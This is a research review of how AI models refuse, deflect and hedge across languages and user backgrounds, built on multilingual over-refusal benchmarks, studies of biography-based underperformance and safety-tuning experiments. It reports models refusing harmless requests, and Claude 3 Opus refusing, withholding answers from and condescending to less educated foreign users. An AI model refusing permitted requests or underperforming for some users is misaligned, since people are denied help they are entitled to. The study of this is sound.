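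A second model checked the results and separated prompts that a system could answer in full from those where a good answer would have to leave out some harmful detail. Only the first kind, 29,598 harmless prompts in 60 languages, counts towards over-refusal. The table gives over-refusal rates for eight models as their developers released them. The African column is a simple average of the rates for Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yorùbá and Zulu.

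| Model | English | All 60 languages | Five African languages | Languages with a higher rate than English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3% | 31.8% | 25.0% | 9 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 33.0% | 25.1% | 5.5% | 4 |
| Apertus-8B | 20.9% | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1 |
| Apertus-70B | 15.2% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 11.7% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.1% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 16 |
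| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.7% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 56 |

Seven of the eight models refused more often in English than they did on average, and several other languages with a lot of text had similar refusal rates. Apertus-v1.5-8B, for example, refused 41.0% of harmless prompts in Chinese and 36.0% in German, but 7.1% in Welsh, 5.1% in Basque, 0.6% in Zulu and none in Hausa. For this model at least, speakers of languages with more data seem to get more refusals.

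The English figures are less certain than the averages because they rest on at most 200 original requests. For Apertus-8B, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 15% to 27% in English and 8% to 13% across all 60 languages, so the difference is clear. It is also clear for Olmo-3-7B, a smaller relative of the Olmo model in the table, which refused 10.3% in English and 2.7% on average. Llama-3.1-8B refused 6.4% in English and 4.5% on average, but the intervals overlap, so there may be no real difference. All three models ranked in the same order on a second set of prompts in 44 languages. Apertus-8B refused 34.1% of these in English and 12.5% on average, Olmo-3-7B 12.9% and 3.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B 8.9% and 7.4%.

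The main doubt about these figures is still that human raters endorsed only 65% of the "harmless" labels, a share that varied a great deal by language. The two English raters endorsed 79 of the 80 labels they saw, harmful and harmless together, and so did the two German raters, so the raters for the other nine languages endorsed only about 53% of the harmless labels. If more of the prompts labeled harmless in those languages in fact asked for something harmful, more of the refusals there were correct, and the measured over-refusal rates are too high. Correcting for this would widen the gap between English and the other languages. However, each language had only one or two raters, and some of them may have been stricter than others. None of the 11 languages was African.

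The prompts also differ in content between languages, because Gemma filled the blanks separately in each one. The checking model then rejected about two in five of the harmless candidates. The accepted English prompts contained 1,218 filled blanks, the Amharic ones 641 and the Armenian ones 251. A difference in refusals between two languages could therefore come partly from what the prompts asked. Raters also gave the English prompts 4.99 out of 5 for how natural they sounded, and the Greek ones 3.38.

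### Refusals that depend on naming a group

The largest contrast between two languages comes from *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026), a study of social bias. The researchers combined 50 sentence openings, such as "A ... is known for", with the names of social groups to make 4,900 English prompts, which they translated into Swahili with Google Translate. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete each sentence in under 30 tokens. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, or 3.4%, and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

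GPT-5.2 refused 3.4% of the English prompts overall, but its refusal rate was much higher for a few groups. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues give refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". These percentages match 30, 20 and 15 of the 169 refusals, so they are probably shares of all refusals rather than refusal rates. If each group appeared once with each of the 50 openings, as the total of 4,900 prompts suggests, GPT-5.2 refused 60%, 40% and 30% of the English prompts about these groups.

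Zhang and colleagues infer that particular English words trigger the refusals, whatever the sentence means. They looked for a mechanism in Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, using the logit lens, which shows what word the model would predict at each stage of its processing. When the model processed a Swahili prompt, the English name of the group ranked on average below 40,000th among about 150,000 possible tokens, so it would be unlikely to set off a trigger tied to the English word. This is weak evidence about why GPT-5.2 refused, because Qwen-2.5-3B is far smaller and the test used only 27 pairs of prompts.

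The explanation cannot apply to refusals in general. In tests by Akinode and colleagues, GPT-5.2 refused 68% of harmless prompts in Swahili and 72% in English, so it evidently can refuse in Swahili, at least when a prompt resembles a harmful request. Any trigger that works only in English is probably limited to certain words, such as the names of groups.

The count of zero may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues explain how they graded stereotypes, sentiment and similarity, but not how they detected refusals. If they searched for English phrases, they would have missed refusals in Swahili. They also state that translation quality did not affect the difference in refusals, which seems too strong. Native speakers found systematic errors in the Swahili prompts, including a wrong word for "Sikh", and a wrong name might not trigger a refusal that the correct one would. Still, many of the translations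 would have to be bad to explain why none of the 4,900 Swahili prompts produced a refusal.

It is also unclear whether the refusals were mistakes. Zhang and colleagues call them false refusals because the prompts were neutral and had no hostile purpose. But an opening such as "A Black person tends to" invites a generalisation, and the automatic grader found stereotypes in 43.4% of GPT-5.2's English completions and 44.8% of its Swahili ones. Arguably, the model was right to decline some of these prompts in English and should have declined them in Swahili too.

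On prompts about race and ethnicity, 39.2% of completions in English contained stereotypes, compared with 51.2% in Swahili. The refusals may explain most of this difference. The published statistics imply about 600 such prompts in each language, and GPT-5.2 refused 104 of them in English. If those refusals were counted as free of stereotypes, the rate among the English prompts it did complete was about 47%.

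Gemini's results show that replies can differ even when refusals do not. Its stereotype rate was almost the same in both languages, but its stereotyped completions were blander in Swahili. The share with a neutral tone doubled from 19.8% to 40.1%, while the share with a positive tone fell from 28.1% to 13.6%. Zhang and colleagues think the model writes more cautiously in Swahili because its command of the language is weaker.

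### Where other languages get more refusals than English

Llama-3.3-70B is the clearest exception in the 60-language test. It refused 0.7% of harmless prompts in English and a larger share in 56 of the other 59 languages, but the highest rates were mostly not in the least-resourced languages. Dutch had the highest rate, at 27.8%, followed by Estonian at 19.8% and Swedish at 15.8%. The model refused 12.6% of prompts in Spanish, 0.3% in Yorùbá and none in Amharic. Some smaller languages did have high rates, including Galician at 14.4%, Icelandic at 11.5% and Basque at 10.2%.

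Gemma-4-31B comes closer to the pattern people might expect, with more refusals in less-resourced languages. It refused 4.1% of harmless prompts in English, 5.5% in Yorùbá, Swahili and Basque, and 6.0% in Armenian and Icelandic. But these differences are only 1 or 2 points, and English rates in this test can be off by several points. Gemma also refused less often in Amharic and Zulu than in English. It wrote the prompts, which could have made it less likely to refuse them.

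Ning and colleagues found a stronger exception in an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested in 12 languages. Its vulnerability score, which combines failures to recognise harmful content with unsafe replies, was better (lower) in Arabic (7.0) and Thai (5.9) than in English (14.0). But the model was also highly oversensitive in Arabic and Thai. Ning and colleagues suggest that its training may have lacked harmless borderline examples in these languages. A model that has seen few such examples could learn to avoid anything that looks dangerous.

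This is evidence of more excessive caution in some languages other than English, but not in the least-resourced ones. Ning and colleagues class Arabic and Thai as medium-resource. Claude's vulnerability scores were 24.0 in Bengali and 26.6 in Malay, their two low-resource languages, so it was probably not especially cautious there.

Their oversensitivity rate is also a poor guide to refusals, because it averages how often a model marks harmless content as harmful in a multiple-choice test and how often it refuses harmless requests. A model that gets 50% of the harmless test items wrong and refuses 10% of harmless requests has a rate of 30%, and so does a model that gets 10% wrong and refuses 50%. Some of the data were also collected separately in each language, so the prompts do not all match.

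### Fewer refusals can come with fewer answers

Refusal rates alone would make some African languages look better served than English. The next table shows Akinode and colleagues' results on the 100 harmless prompts, averaged across the eight models.

| Language | Answered | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.6% | 47.8% | 12.6% |
| Swahili | 37.6% | 44.6% | 17.8% |
| Hausa | 31.5% | 44.3% | 24.3% |
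| Igbo | 34.4% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Amharic | 31.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Chichewa | 31.3% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Yorùbá | 28.8% | 33.0% | 38.3% |

Yorùbá had the fewest refusals but also the fewest answers, because deflections were so common. Swahili, which has the most data of the six African languages, was closest to English on all three measures.

On average, refusals were rarer in the African languages because more replies were deflections, not because the models were more willing to help. With deflections excluded, 55% of replies in English were refusals, the same share as in the African languages. This comparison is imperfect because the remaining prompts no longer match exactly. Not every deflection comes from poor comprehension either, since about one in eight English replies was also labelled a deflection.

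Results varied between models, which the average does not show. Excluding deflections, GPT-5.2 refused 82% of prompts in English and 71% in the African languages, so it does seem to have been less cautious in those languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 47% and 38%, and Grok 4.3 also refused somewhat less in the African languages. The other five models refused slightly more in the African languages on this measure. GPT-4o, for example, refused 52% in English and 57% in the African languages.

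Six of the eight models answered fewer prompts in the African languages than in English. DeepSeek 3.2 had the largest relative drop, from 41% to 28%. Grok 4.3 answered 41% in both. GPT-5.2 answered more prompts in each of the six African languages than in English, averaging 24% against 16%, so English speakers were its worst-served group on this test. These figures probably overstate how well the models serve speakers of any of these languages, because an answer counts even if it is inaccurate.

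Better comprehension does not necessarily reduce refusals. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, deflections in the African languages fell from 27% to 17%, but refusals rose from 41% to 59%, and the share of prompts answered fell from 32% to 24%. Refusals also rose in English, from 45% to 72%. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, deflections in the African languages fell from 32% to 16%, but refusals rose from 31% to 44%, and answers rose only from 37% to 41%. Speakers of less-resourced languages may therefore meet more refusals as models get better at understanding those languages, unless developers also reduce over-refusal. The developers changed much else between these versions, so the figures do not show that better comprehension caused the extra refusals.

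The same problem affects how to read the very low refusal rates in the 60-language test, where Neuwinger and colleagues did not count deflections separately. Apertus-8B refused 20.9% of harmless prompts in English and none in Yorùbá. It complied with 9.6% of harmful requests in Yorùbá, not much more than the 6.8% in English. Many of its Yorùbá replies probably neither refused nor contained anything useful, whether the request was harmful or not. Otherwise, these figures would mean that a small model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests far better in Yorùbá than in English.

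## Are answers more hedged, or users treated worse, when no language barrier exists?

AI systems hedge differently in different languages, but there is little sign that they hedge more in less-resourced ones. If anything, they seem to hedge too little there, stating wrong answers confidently. People who write in English can also be treated worse if the system has information suggesting that they are non-native speakers or had little schooling. The clearest difference in refusals comes from one model, Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024. Tests of newer models have found weaker effects, mostly in what the answers leave out.

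### When more hedging is right

A hedge is useful if it warns the reader that an answer is more likely than usual to be wrong. If a system adds the same disclaimer to every answer, the reader learns nothing from it. Checking accuracy can distinguish the two cases, because answers with a useful hedge should be wrong more often than answers without one.

Whether to hedge also depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose that, compared with a hedged reply, a plain wrong answer about a medicine does nine times as much harm as a plain right answer does good. A plain answer is then worth giving only if its chance of being right is above 90%, the point at which the expected good equals the expected harm.

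Now suppose a system receives 100 such questions in English and the same 100 in a less-resourced language. In English, it has a 95% chance of being right on 80 questions and a 60% chance on the other 20. In the second language, it has a 95% chance on only 40 questions and a 60% chance on the other 60. The table shows the results of following the 90% rule in both languages, and of hedging only 20 answers in the second language to match English.

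| | English | Second language, 90% rule | Second language, hedging matched to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Plain answers | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Plain answers that are wrong | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Share of plain answers that are wrong | 5% | 5% | 22.5% |

In this case, the system should hedge three times as often in the less-resourced language. Speakers of that language still get fewer answers they can act on, but removing the warnings would only hide the errors.

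AI systems make more errors in lower-resource languages. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five open models in European languages and found that they consistently fabricated content more often in the lower-resource ones, particularly Icelandic. One of the open models in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) answered 54.9% of questions correctly in high-resource languages and 35.1% in low-resource ones. Its confidence also differed from its accuracy by an average of 27 points in the low-resource languages, compared with 17 in the high-resource ones. Such a system has more reason to hedge in low-resource languages, but its confidence is a less reliable guide to when it should.

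### Deciding when not to answer

A system can also abstain by declining to answer because it would probably be wrong, not because the request seems dangerous. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran the first study of abstention across languages, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*. They measured how often a model made the right choice, which was to answer when its answer was correct and abstain when its answer was wrong.

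One method asks the model to state its confidence as a number. With the multilingual model Aya-13B, this led to the right choice on 61.3% of questions in high-resource languages and 48.6% in seven South Asian languages with less data. In the South Asian languages, the model gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question, so its stated confidence was useless as a warning.

Feng and colleagues got better results by having the model criticise its own draft answer in three related languages before deciding. With GPT-4, this raised the share of right choices in the South Asian languages to 68%, from about 62% with the best existing method. The figure for high-resource languages was 79%.

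These scores do not show whether a model abstains too much or too little, but research on confidence suggests that models abstain too little. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that tuning made models overconfident in low-resource languages, even when the tuning data did not include those languages and accuracy did not improve. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces overconfidence in English to tuning on ratings from people who disliked expressions of uncertainty.

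A model's instructions can change which language has more mistaken abstentions. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested models on 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants in English, French and Greek. When the prompt only asked for a solution, two Qwen3 models wrongly called solvable problems unsolvable less often in Greek than in English. When the prompt also allowed them to say that a problem had no solution, they and Gemma-4-31B made this mistake more often in French and Greek than in English. An operator's instruction to admit uncertainty could therefore affect languages unequally. However, French and Greek are far from the least-resourced languages, and calling a problem unsolvable is narrower than admitting ignorance.

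The models' internal activity seems to contain more information about whether a problem is solvable than their answers express. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity to predict whether a problem was solvable. A single classifier for all three languages did at least as well as a separate one for each. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) reports a similar result for questions that a model can and cannot answer. It finds that the internal signal differs between languages in a regular way, so researchers can transfer it from one language to another without retraining the model.

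### How people read the same hedge

A well-placed hedge may not work equally well in every language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models from 2024 to answer multiple-choice questions with a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. GPT-4o used weak phrases, such as "I think", in 59% of its Japanese answers but about 4% of its English ones. It used strong phrases, such as "I am 100% sure", in 80% of its Mandarin answers, 53% of its German ones and 42% of its English ones. These differences broadly match how people speak and write in those languages.

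The phrases were poor guides to accuracy. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, and two Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded sure or doubtful. By the test above, the Llama models' hedges were mostly habit. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found the same in small models that had only been pretrained. Their use of phrases such as "not sure" followed the style of their training text and was no more frequent on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

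Rathi and colleagues also recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard trivia questions in English and in their other language, each with the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The table combines their choices with GPT-4o's error rates.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
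|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Confident answers that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated chance that a confident answer is wrong and the reader relies on it | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

People relied even on answers with weak phrases more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because such phrases are so common in Japanese that readers discount them. A translated disclaimer may therefore fail to warn readers. The last row of the table applies only to confident answers, which were probably less common in Japanese, so the overall risk to Japanese readers may be lower than that row suggests. All these languages have plenty of data, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment with speakers of a language that has less.

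### Medical hedges and who is asking

Newer models rarely refuse medical questions. In nine languages, *HealMed* (2026) found refusal rates of 0.06% or less for three of four models, while the fourth, GPT-4o, refused 2.0% of questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili. Excessive disclaimers can also be rare. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese, made by varying the wording of 60 low-risk health questions. On a five-point scale where 1 is best, the models averaged almost exactly 1 for both avoiding the question and adding excessive disclaimers.

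Advice to see a professional is much more common when the questions concern mental health treatment. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found it in 85% of 35,055 replies from 41 models. The rate was 95% when the user was a patient or caregiver and 66% when the user was a clinician with the same case. That difference is partly sensible, since a clinician is already a professional. But some disclaimers look more like a developer's habit. In 91% of its replies, Qwen 3.5 Plus said it was not qualified to give medical advice, while 21 other models did so in fewer than 2% of theirs.

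### Biographies of non-native speakers

Hedging according to a user's job may be reasonable, but a system might also respond to a user's schooling, nationality or command of English. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by placing a short biography of the user before each question. They used only multiple-choice questions in English, 817 from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They told GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B to choose one option, and ran each test four times.

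Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) give examples of the biographies in an earlier version of the paper. One educated native speaker is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and one educated non-native speaker is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes that her English is "not so perfect, yes?". The less educated users are Jimmy, who hunts and repairs cars in small-town Texas, and Alexei, who fishes and repairs cars in a Russian village.

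On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than when they were given no biography. The effects on SciQ were less consistent. To separate the effect of education from that of country, the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in education, for one American and one Iranian user. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

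| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
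| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude shows the clearest pattern. Its SciQ score barely changed for an educated Iranian and fell by 4 points for a less educated American, but fell by 26 points for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4 shows almost no effect here, although its SciQ score fell by 2 or 3 points for another set of less educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Llama's results are hard to read as bias against disadvantaged users, because its SciQ score fell about as much for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian. Every biography lowered that score, and most raised its TruthfulQA score.

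The differences in refusals were even more concentrated in one model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it endorsed none of the options. The rates below are averages over both tests.

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| US, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| US, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
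| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude refused less educated foreign users about three times as often as users with no biography, but it did not refuse educated foreigners or less educated Americans noticeably more often. GPT-4 and Llama refused most often when there was no biography. A refusal counts as a failure to answer correctly, so refusals account for part of Claude's loss of accuracy.

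Claude refused to give some users information that it gave to others. When given no user biography, it correctly answered an exam question about which bombs release much of their energy as heat. When the biography described a less educated Russian, it declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. It also refused to tell a less educated user when ovulation usually occurs, a safe question that it answered for other users.

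These results show that a disparity can depend on who is asking as well as on the language of the request. Comparing refusal rates by language would miss this disparity because every question was in English.

### Condescending replies

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read Claude's refusals and looked for condescending, patronising or mocking language. They report such language in 43.74% of cases for less educated users, and in under 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. In one refusal, Claude told a user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

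It is unclear what the 43.74% is a share of. The paper presents it as a finding about refusals, but several of its examples of condescension contain a correct answer, such as a reply in broken English explaining that the user wants a bar graph. The researchers also did the labelling themselves and do not report how closely they agreed with each other.

In some replies, Claude seems to have played the person described in the biography instead of addressing the user. When asked how to beat inflation, it wrote that "in my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". In another reply, it used an exaggerated rural dialect and apologised that its own expertise was in car repair and whittling, which are Jimmy's hobbies. The prompt made this mistake easier because it placed a first-person introduction directly before the question without explaining whose it was. A real user would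 still find such a reply insulting, but one who had not supplied a biography would be less likely to receive it.

### Are the biographies too artificial?

Few people write a paragraph about their village before asking a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that generated biographies can be caricatures. They reply that ChatGPT's memory feature stores similar facts about users, and that models can infer traits such as education from how people write. They also tested biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students and report no systematic difference from the generated ones.

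That last check is limited because the researchers could not find suitable real biographies of less educated people, so the largest effects depend entirely on generated or edited text. Llama's results also differed between the two kinds of biography. It scored 67% to 77% on SciQ with the generated biographies of educated users but 89% to 91% with the ones based on real students, which is no worse than with no biography. Claude still scored lower for Iranians with the more realistic text. On TruthfulQA, it scored 75.8% for an Iranian man and 72.3% for an Iranian woman, compared with 78.2% with no biography, while its scores for Chinese students rose.

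Evidence from real accounts supports part of the defence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that Wang, Ho and Koyejo, in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), had ChatGPT users enter test prompts themselves and found that the model generally performed worse when it had personal information about them. This suggests that stored facts can affect answers outside the laboratory, but not that they worsen answers more for non-native speakers.

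### Newer models and more natural cues

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) reports the closest test on newer models, replacing the biography with one line in the assistant's memory. Five models answered 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety. Two automatic graders checked whether each answer left out something critical, such as a carbon monoxide warning for someone setting up a generator. Cahyono had predicted that a line about the user's background would raise the share of answers with such omissions by at least 10 percentage points in two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

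A note that English was the user's second language raised the share by 8 percentage points for Gemini (95% confidence interval 1 to 15). For the other models, the increase was 5 points or less and could have been due to chance. A note that the user had left school at 15 had no clear effect on any model.

This is encouraging, but it is not a direct replication. Cahyono measured omissions, not refusals or accuracy, and did not test poor English together with little schooling, the combination that affected Claude 3 Opus most. The five models were also inexpensive, and each answered every question only once per background, so the study could have missed smaller effects.

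The same models responded much more to stored notes about a user's preferences and feelings. A note that the user preferred short, simple answers raised Gemini's share of incomplete answers from 16% to 64%. A note that the user was anxious and not good with numbers raised the share by 7 to 12 percentage points in three models, compared with irrelevant notes of similar length. With this second note, DeepSeek's written reasoning included a plan to leave out information because of the user in 78% of cases, compared with 1% without it. If a system infers such traits from hesitant English, a non-native speaker could receive less information even if the system never records their background.

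Two other studies leave out biographies and change only how the user writes. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real users' writing requests from Chinese into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. They rated fluency from 1 to 4 on separate dimensions such as vocabulary and spelling. A one-point improvement in one dimension was associated with an increase in reply quality of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with an increase of about 0.21 points.

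Less fluent writers therefore got somewhat worse help, but not necessarily because the models treated them differently because of who they were. Content was one of the two dimensions with the largest effects, and requests at its lowest level were meant to contain vague or off-topic ideas. A vague request will usually get a worse reply whoever writes it. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, better spelling and vocabulary still went with better replies, but better grammar went with slightly worse ones. The study did not measure refusals.

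Xu and colleagues compared questions that expressed the same medical need in either precise medical terms or simpler, less organised language. All five models answered both kinds of question, but their answers to the simpler wording consistently left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 replies, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Asking in English rather than Chinese had no consistent effect across the models.

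Switching to English may therefore solve only part of the problem for someone who speaks a less-resourced language. A Yorùbá speaker who switches could avoid many of the deflections that Akinode and colleagues found, but still get a less detailed answer than a fluent English speaker with the same question. Detecting this would require comparing users within one language as well as requests across languages.

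## Does safety tuning cause the difference?

Safety tuning can change which language communities get more refusals of harmless requests, even reversing the order. When Neuwinger and colleagues gave several open models further safety tuning, over-refusal in other languages rose relative to English, though by very different amounts, and some models ended up refusing less in both English and the other languages. Tuning seems to explain much less of the off-target replies common in African languages. Those probably come mostly from weak comprehension, which originates in pretraining.

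### The missing comparison

To claim that safety tuning causes a refusal gap is to claim something about a model that usually doesn't exist. That model would have the same pretraining and the same practice at answering questions, but no training in what to refuse. The effect of the tuning is the difference between two gaps:

effect on the gap = refusal gap with safety tuning − refusal gap without it

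Comparing refusal rates across languages in a finished model can't show whether safety tuning caused the difference, however many prompts a researcher uses. Suppose two models each refuse 12% of harmless requests in Hausa and 4% in English, a gap of 8 percentage points. Without safety tuning, the first model would refuse nothing in either language, so tuning caused the whole gap. The second would still refuse 8% of the Hausa requests, replying that it can't understand them, and none of the English ones. Tuning added 4 points in each language, so it caused none of the second model's gap.

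A pretrained model is a poor substitute for one trained to answer questions but not to refuse, because it continues text instead of answering. Pretrained Apertus-8B had an average over-refusal rate of 1.6% on one of Neuwinger and colleagues' test sets and 44.3% on the other, and in some languages they could score fewer than 30 of its replies. These figures are very weak evidence of how the model would treat real users if nobody had taught it to refuse.

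### Comparing two changes

Difference-in-differences, a method that economists often use to study policies, compares the change in one group with the change in another. In the usual version, a policy affects only one group, and the other shows what would have happened anyway. For refusals, the calculation is:

(rate in the other language after tuning − rate before) − (rate in English after − rate before)

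This equals the change in the refusal gap.

Shahn (2023), in *Subgroup Difference in Differences to Identify Effect Modification Without a Control Group*, considers a policy that affects everyone. In his example, a state raises its minimum wage and wants to know whether men's quality of life changed more than women's. If the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, subtracting one group's change from the other's gives the difference between the two effects, even when the size of each effect is unknown. Shahn calls the parallel-trends assumption "extremely strong and untestable".

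The assumption is much safer for a language model than for a state's population, because a model doesn't change unless someone retrains it. Neuwinger and colleagues also had the models always choose the most probable next token, which removes most random variation between tests. The change in each language is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of the extra training in that language. The main weakness is the grading. If tuning made a model's Swahili refusals more formulaic, for example, an automatic grader might catch more of them, and the measured rate would rise even if the true rate did not.

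### An experiment in 60 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues started with models that their developers had already safety-tuned, so the experiment measures only the effect of additional safety tuning. They built the new training data from 2,000 harmful English requests, using the same template method as for their test prompts, and expanded them into 44 languages including English. Refusals of harmful requests made up 10.5% of the training signal, and answers to harmless requests made up 16%. The other 73.5% was general instruction data, from which they had removed replies that opened with a refusal.

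Direct preference optimisation (DPO) followed this supervised fine-tuning, using pairs of replies that mostly came from the model itself. In 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus-8B, the preferred reply was a helpful answer to a harmless request and the rejected reply was a refusal. This second stage therefore mainly discouraged over-refusal.

The table shows refusal rates for harmless prompts in 60 languages. The prompts came from a different source than the training data. The gap is the average rate in the other languages minus the rate in English, so a negative number means more refusals in English.

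| Model and stage | English | Other languages | Gap (points) | Change in gap since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, start | 10.3% | 2.7% | −7.6 | |
| after supervised tuning | 10.3% | 28.4% | +18.1 | +25.7 |
| after both stages | 10.1% | 19.8% | +9.7 | +17.3 |
| Apertus-8B, start | 20.8% | 10.3% | −10.5 | |
| after supervised tuning | 10.2% | 13.4% | +3.2 | +13.7 |
| after both stages | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 | +10.6 |
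| Llama-3.1-8B, start | 6.4% | 4.5% | −1.9 | |
| after supervised tuning | 6.4% | 14.1% | +7.7 | +9.6 |
| after both stages | 5.8% | 5.3% | −0.5 | +1.4 |

The averages include English itself, but leaving it out would change them by less than half a point.

Olmo is the clearest case of tuning creating a gap. Its English rate did not change, while its rate in other languages rose tenfold, and the second stage undid only about a third of the increase. In Llama, the second stage removed nearly all of the increase, and the remaining 1.4-point change is well within sampling error. On the second test set, which covers 44 languages, the changes after both stages were 14.6 points for Olmo, 22.6 for Apertus and 1.1 for Llama. A newer Apertus model, v1.5, showed changes of 8.1 and 15.1 points on the two sets.

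Some of the increase may be correct refusals, because human raters rejected about 47% of the "harmless" labels outside English and German. Supervised tuning cut Olmo's average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 21.5% to 4.3%, while its English rate stayed at about 1%. If Olmo responded to the mislabelled prompts as it did to the harmful ones, its refusal rate on them would have risen by about 17 points, adding about 8 points to the measured over-refusal rate. This rough upper estimate leaves most of Olmo's 25.7-point increase unexplained.

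Many of the new refusals were also hedges or partial answers rather than full refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues had a second model regrade a sample of replies from Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and it agreed on whether over-refusal had risen or fallen at each stage. But most of the over-refusal after supervised tuning disappeared when they counted only full refusals. This check did not include Olmo, which had the largest increase.

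### English is not a control group

The training data included English, so the change in English does not show what would have happened without tuning. In Apertus-8B, refusals fell by 14.6 points in English and by an average of 4 points in other languages. Treating English as an untreated control would wrongly suggest that tuning added 10.6 points of refusals in the other languages. English speakers had been refused more often before tuning, and the larger fall in English left the two groups almost equal.

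The result also depends on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting rate, because English started with more refusals than the other languages. Over-refusal by Apertus-8B fell by 70% in English and 39% in the other languages, so English still improved more in relative terms, but the two measures could disagree in other cases.

A true control would be a language that tuning could not affect. *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings* (2024) explains that with such a control, the usual difference-in-differences calculation applies. Without one, a researcher can only set bounds on the effect by assuming limits for the comparison group. No language in this experiment clearly qualifies, because refusals evidently spread even to languages without safety examples, though less strongly. Sixteen of the test languages, including Hausa, Icelandic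 and Zulu, did not appear in the safety training data, yet Olmo's average over-refusal in them rose from 2.3% to 14.1%. In the 43 languages other than English that did appear, it rose from 2.6% to 22.1%.

Low starting rates also make increases in refusals hard to interpret. Before the new tuning, Olmo refused 0.3% of harmless requests in Swahili, perhaps because it often failed to understand them. If tuning taught it to recognise more requests, or just to produce a refusal in Swahili, some new refusals would have replaced useless replies, and users would have lost little in those cases. Neuwinger and colleagues did not count deflections, so their figures do not show how many of the new refusals replaced good answers.

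### Which languages got more refusals

The averages hide large differences between languages. The next table gives over-refusal before the new tuning and after both stages.

| Language | Olmo-3-7B | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.3% → 10.1% | 20.8% → 6.2% | 6.4% → 5.8% |
| French | 7.3% → 17.4% | 24.0% → 4.8% | 8.4% → 2.7% |
| Vietnamese | 7.3% → 21.9% | 18.9% → 6.6% | 14.5% → 1.9% |
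| Korean | 1.1% → 36.2% | 5.4% → 10.3% | 1.0% → 5.9% |
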